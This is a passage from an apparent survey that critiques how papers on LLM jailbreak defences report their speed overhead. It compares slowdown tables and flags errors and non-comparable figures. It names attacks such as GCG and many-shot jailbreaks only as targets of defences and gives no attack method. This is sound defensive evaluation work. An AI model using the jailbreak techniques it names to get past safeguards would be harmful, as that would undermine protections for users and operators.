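Xu and colleagues used a small sample of 80 prompts to "simulate diverse real-world scenarios". Sixty were attacks, ten from each of six methods, and 20 were harmless, whereas most requests to a real service are harmless. Llama 2 refuses more attacks than Vicuna, so its answers were probably shorter. That may be why Self-Examination and paraphrasing, which both add a step outside the answer, have higher ratios on Llama 2.

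Xu and colleagues say they excluded defences that at least double the ATGR, yet their table includes paraphrasing, at 2.15× on Llama 2. They may have applied the rule to its average across the two models, which is just under 2×. The rule removes slow methods such as rewinding from the comparison. The table can therefore show that SafeDecoding is about as fast as other fast defences, but not how much time it saves compared with repeated correction.

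The perplexity filter's 0.88× can't be a real speedup, because the filter has to run a model over the prompt before generation starts. This adds time to any answer the filter lets through, but when it rejects a prompt, the system returns a fixed sentence almost instantly. The filter stopped all the GCG attacks and had little effect on the others. If the ten GCG prompts counted as taking no time, the average over all 80 prompts would be 70/80, or 0.875, which rounds to the figure reported for both models.

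Xu and colleagues knew about this problem, because they timed Self-Examination on its original answers, without the filter that replaces harmful ones. They apparently didn't make the same correction for the perplexity filter. The resulting error of at least 12 percent is larger than SafeDecoding's measured delay of 3 to 7 percent.

### MirrorShield's comparison by ATGR

*MirrorShield* (Pu, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same measure for a defence with far more steps. An 11-billion-parameter model writes harmless "mirrors" of the prompt, with similar length and grammar. GPT-4o checks them, and the system keeps the first five that pass. It then compares how the protected model's attention is spread over the prompt and over the mirrors. If the prompt looks risky, the system has the model simplify it and repeats the comparison.

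| Defence | Llama 2 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.982× | 0.984× |
| Self-Reminder | 1.011× | 1.012× |
| In-context defence | 1.013× | 1.014× |
| SafeDecoding | 1.033× | 1.072× |
| MirrorShield | 1.058× | 1.064× |
| Layer-AdvPatcher | 1.067× | 1.043× |
| Paraphrasing | 2.148× | 1.796× |

MirrorShield's figures are hard to reconcile with the row for paraphrasing. Paraphrasing generates one text about as long as the prompt and roughly doubles the time. MirrorShield generates at least five such texts and waits for GPT-4o to judge them, yet this supposedly adds only 6 percent. The simplest explanation is that its figures leave out most of the work before the first token. A user would have to wait for all of those steps, although Pu and colleagues call the overhead negligible.

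Among the other rows, all eight figures for Self-Reminder, in-context defence, SafeDecoding and paraphrasing match those in SafeDecoding's table when rounded to two decimal places. Yet Pu and colleagues used the 13-billion-parameter version of Vicuna instead of the 7-billion one, ten attacks instead of six, and harmless prompts from a different dataset. New measurements under such different conditions would be unlikely to match so closely, so these rows shouldn't count as independent confirmation of SafeDecoding's speed.

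### AlignBeam's table is not a ranking

Chawla and colleagues list end-to-end slowdowns for eight methods or settings. Top-k contrastive decoding and proxy tuning both adjust the main model's predictions using those of other models. Llama Guard is a separate safety classifier that can check either the request or the answer.

| Method | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| AlignBeam, one beam | about 2× |
| Fixed refusal opening | 2.4–3.2× |
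| RAIN | 3.78–4.36× |
| Llama Guard on the answer, three candidates | 3.9–5.5× |
| Llama Guard on the request, three candidates | 4.1–6.0× |
| AlignBeam, three beams | 4.6–6.6× |
| Top-k contrastive decoding | 4.8–5.4× |
| Proxy tuning | 4.9–5.4× |

Chawla and colleagues copied the RAIN row from the RAIN paper. That row covers LLaMA models from 2023 with 30 to 70 billion parameters, while the other rows cover models with 8 billion parameters run on a newer chip. The copied range therefore can't show whether RAIN would be faster or slower than AlignBeam on the same system.

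The Llama Guard rows come from the same system, but their slowdown of 4.1 to 6.0× reflects the test program more than Llama Guard itself. Chawla and colleagues ran the classifier in a program that handles three candidate answers per request. An ordinary request filter reads the request once, and if it blocks the request, the main model writes nothing. The test prompts were all harmful, and in the same paper the request filter led to refusals of 98 to 99 percent of such prompts, so an ordinary installation could have finished most of them sooner than the undefended model.

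Proxy tuning and contrastive decoding ran in the same three-candidate program. AlignBeam's slowdown falls from about 5× to about 2× in its one-beam mode. If proxy tuning benefited as much from dropping the extra candidates, its slowdown would also be about 2×, and its apparent disadvantage would disappear.

The row for the fixed refusal opening is another warning sign. This defence should add almost no delay, yet it is listed as slower than one-beam AlignBeam, which runs a second model. Either the test program was inefficient or the answers differed in length, and readers can't tell which without token counts.

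AlignBeam's own figures contain arithmetic errors. Chawla and colleagues give these times for the three-beam mode on each model:

| Main model | No defence | AlignBeam | Printed slowdown | Slowdown from the seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.3 s | 16.9 s | 5.07× | 5.1× |
| MedLlama 8B | 2.6 s | 13.7 s | 4.88× | 5.3× |
| Finance-Llama 8B | 2.7 s | 17.6 s | 6.51× | 6.5× |
| DeepSeek-Math 7B | 5.6 s | 25.8 s | 6.61× | 4.6× |

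The DeepSeek row is wrong by a wide margin, and rounding can't explain the discrepancy in the MedLlama row either. The Finance-Llama row agrees only because Chawla and colleagues reconstructed its seconds from the slowdown and the speed of similar models. Both ends of the headline range of 4.6 to 6.6× may come from the DeepSeek row, the lower from the seconds and the upper from the printed ratio.

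The test also limited answers to 150 tokens, which exaggerates the relative slowdown from any fixed delay. At 20 ms per token, a one-second check makes a 150-token answer take 1.33 times as long but a 1,000-token answer only 1.05 times as long. Chawla and colleagues timed harmful prompts only, so the table doesn't show how long someone with an ordinary question would wait.

### Counting work instead of seconds

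Researchers can avoid some of these problems by counting something that doesn't depend on the machine, such as defence tokens. Shen and colleagues count none for Jailbreak Antidote and a great many for SmoothLLM and SemanticSmooth, which query the model with several altered copies of the prompt. They say that the number of defence tokens correlates strongly with time to first token.

That relationship can't hold for every kind of defence, because the count weights all tokens equally. A 100-token reminder in the prompt takes a few milliseconds to process, while a hidden 100-token critique takes 2 seconds. The count also excludes work that adds no tokens. Proxy tuning runs extra models at every step and DNAlign does 100 rounds of optimisation per token, yet both would score zero. Any method that edits activations would also score zero, so the measure favours Jailbreak Antidote. CARE's "wait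 tokens" are more informative about a user's wait, since they count only tokens generated while nothing new appears on the screen.

*Attention Slipping* (2025) measures slowdown by counting forward passes. If an ordinary answer takes n passes, SmoothLLM takes 20 × n and Token Highlighter takes n + 1. A server could run SmoothLLM's copies of the prompt as a batch, so the wait need not be twenty times as long. Token Highlighter's extra pass covers the whole prompt and requires a gradient, which is computed before the answer begins, so it takes much longer than a pass for a single token.

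Unlike the other comparisons, *Attention Slipping* tunes the rival defences until they let the same share of attacks through before comparing their slowdowns. Most defences have a setting that trades safety for speed, such as the number of retries, candidates or checks. If safety isn't matched, a defence can look fast because its designers timed it at a weak setting.

FLOPs are a better measure of the load on a busy server than of how long a user waits. A small second model can increase the wait much more than it increases the FLOP count, as He and colleagues found, while parallel best-of-N increases the FLOP count much more than the wait.

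### Refusals shorten the average, and so do successful attacks

A defence that makes a model refuse more often also makes it write less text. This effect is easy to see in Shen and colleagues' timings of Jailbreak Antidote, which separate attacks from ordinary requests.

| Model | Time on attacks | Time on ordinary requests |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.98× | 1.04× |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.85× | 0.98× |
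| Qwen2 72B | 0.86× | 1.01× |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.82× | 1.02× |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.79× | 1.02× |

Shen and colleagues timed the defence on seven models. Generation with the defence took 0.79 to 0.98 times as long as generation without it on attacks, and 0.97 to 1.04 times as long on ordinary requests. They attribute the savings on attacks to shorter responses. For Llama 3 70B, a test that mixed the two kinds of request could produce almost any figure between 0.79 and 1.02×, depending on the share of attacks.

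An automated attacker keeps trying new prompts until one works, so a test of a weak defence ends early. *Capability-Routed Guard* (2026) points out that total time per attack can therefore make weaker defences look faster. It instead reports the time only for requests on which the defence stepped in and stopped the attack. By this measure, its defence on Gemini 2.5 Pro took about as long as two rival defences and much less time than two others.

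This avoids rewarding failure, but it creates a selection problem because each defence is timed on a different set of requests. A weak defence may succeed only against simple attacks, which might also be the quickest to handle. The measure also excludes harmless requests, so it misses the delay caused by false alarms. Timing every defence on one fixed set of prompts, with separate results for harmless requests, would avoid both problems.

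### The same delay gives different ratios

A measured slowdown depends on the speed of the undefended system as much as on the defence, so inefficient software can make a defence's delay look small. Fonseca and colleagues tested SafeNudge on a system that apparently needed 223 ms per token. Adding a 10 ms check to each token would make generation take 1.04 times as long on that system, but 1.5 times as long on a server that needs 20 ms per token.

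Model size has a similar effect. *Understanding In-Context Multimodal Jailbreaks via Posterior Reweighting* (2026) times one defence on several models that read both images and text. The defence adds 17.6 percent to the running time of a 2-billion-parameter model, but only 9.4 percent to that of a 30-billion-parameter one. The paper attributes this to the harm detector taking nearly the same time on every model, but the added delay doubled, from 0.13 to 0.27 seconds. The percentage fell because the larger model takes almost four times as long to run without the defence, 2.86 seconds compared with 0.74.

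A defence that adds little delay on short prompts can be slow on long ones. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) measures delays on Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that contain 64 example exchanges. Adding one safety example took 0.05 seconds, and adding ten took about 0.3. A perplexity filter, the same kind that appears to speed up generation in SafeDecoding's table, added about 0.9 seconds because it needs another forward pass over the long prompt. Goal prioritization, which tells the model to put safety before helpfulness, added about 7.5 seconds.

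An overhead given only in seconds can also be ambiguous. *Sysformer* (2025), which adapts the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) to each request, reports average overheads of 21.5 to 27.5 seconds on JailbreakBench. It calls them "minimal in most cases" but gives no times for the undefended models. An extra 20 seconds per answer would be a very long delay. The figures are more plausibly totals for all 200 JailbreakBench prompts, or about a tenth of a second per prompt, because Sysformer runs only once per answer. Times without the defence would have shown which reading is correct.

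The number of requests in a batch also changes the ratio, as DNAlign's results showed. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026), which presents a guard model, avoids this problem by calculating speedups only against one closely related guard at the same batch size. It also lists times for other guards but warns that different hardware, batch sizes and settings make them "not directly comparable".

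### Testing several defences on one machine

The most direct way to make slowdown figures comparable is to have one group test all the defences on the same system, preferably a group that isn't promoting any of them. Niloy and Rahaman (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, tested four simple defences and proposed none of their own. They used Ollama, a program for running models on a local machine, and 20 attack prompts per model.

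On Mistral 7B, the average answer took 4.2 seconds without a defence, 7.0 seconds with paraphrasing (a slowdown of 1.67×) and 3.4 seconds with a safety reminder. On Llama 3.1 8B, the reminder also appeared to reduce the time, from 3.1 to 2.4 seconds. Niloy and Rahaman attribute these differences to the order of the tests and to warm-up, since a system often handles its first requests more slowly, and don't claim a speedup. Refusals may also have contributed, because the reminder cut the attack success rate from 50 to 10 percent on Mistral and from 45 to 5 percent on Llama.

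Even on one machine, a defence that adds work measured about 20 percent faster than no defence. The test ran each prompt once, in a fixed order, and the paper treats differences of about a second as within the variation from run order. When answers take 3 to 4 seconds, such a test can detect the delay from paraphrasing but not from a reminder or SafeDecoding. The requests also ran one after another, so the test doesn't show how the defences would perform on a busy server.

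Zhao and colleagues timed their probing defence against two others on ordinary instructions, which suit an estimate of the effect on most users. A self-evaluation defence added 1.60 seconds, for a slowdown of 1.30×. Backtranslation, which guesses the request from the answer and tests whether the model would refuse it, added 6.34 seconds, for a slowdown of 2.19×. The table gives both seconds and ratios, and in every row they work out to 5.3 to 5.4 seconds for the undefended model, so the figures are at least consistent with each other.

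The next table collects results for defences that appear in more than one paper. It leaves out the MirrorShield figures that match SafeDecoding's.

| Defence | SafeDecoding's test | Other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter | 0.88× | 0.98× (Pu and colleagues); 0.9 s added (*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*) |
| Safety reminder | 1.01× | 0.77× and 0.81× (Niloy and Rahaman) |
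| In-context defence | 1.01× | 0.3 s added (*Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration*) |
| Paraphrasing | 1.80× and 2.15× | 1.67× (Niloy and Rahaman) |

Paraphrasing is clearly slow in every test, but the order of the other three isn't reliable. Readers can use published figures to distinguish a defence that adds a few percent from one that takes several times as long, or from a search that takes 75 times as long. But differences as small as 1.03× versus 1.07× aren't enough to conclude that one defence is faster when the figures come from different papers, or even from the same paper if the test was small.

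### What a usable speed report must state

An operator who wants to predict the delay on another system needs the following information:

- the undefended model's time in seconds, on the same machine and with the usual optimisations switched on, including speculative decoding
- end-to-end time and time to first token, each with a median and a 95th percentile as well as a mean
- the average length of prompts and displayed answers, the number of hidden tokens, and any limit on length
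- separate times for harmless requests, blocked attacks and successful attacks, all from the same fixed set of prompts
- the share of harmless requests that triggered a correction or a refusal
- the attack success rate at the exact settings used for the timing
- the model, chip, serving software, batch size and number of simultaneous requests
- which steps ran in parallel, and whether the clock included calls to outside models
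- the number of prompts and repetitions, the order of the tests, the warm-up and the variation between runs
- one-off costs, such as training a second model or calibrating a threshold
- the origin of every figure in a comparison, with copied and reconstructed values clearly marked
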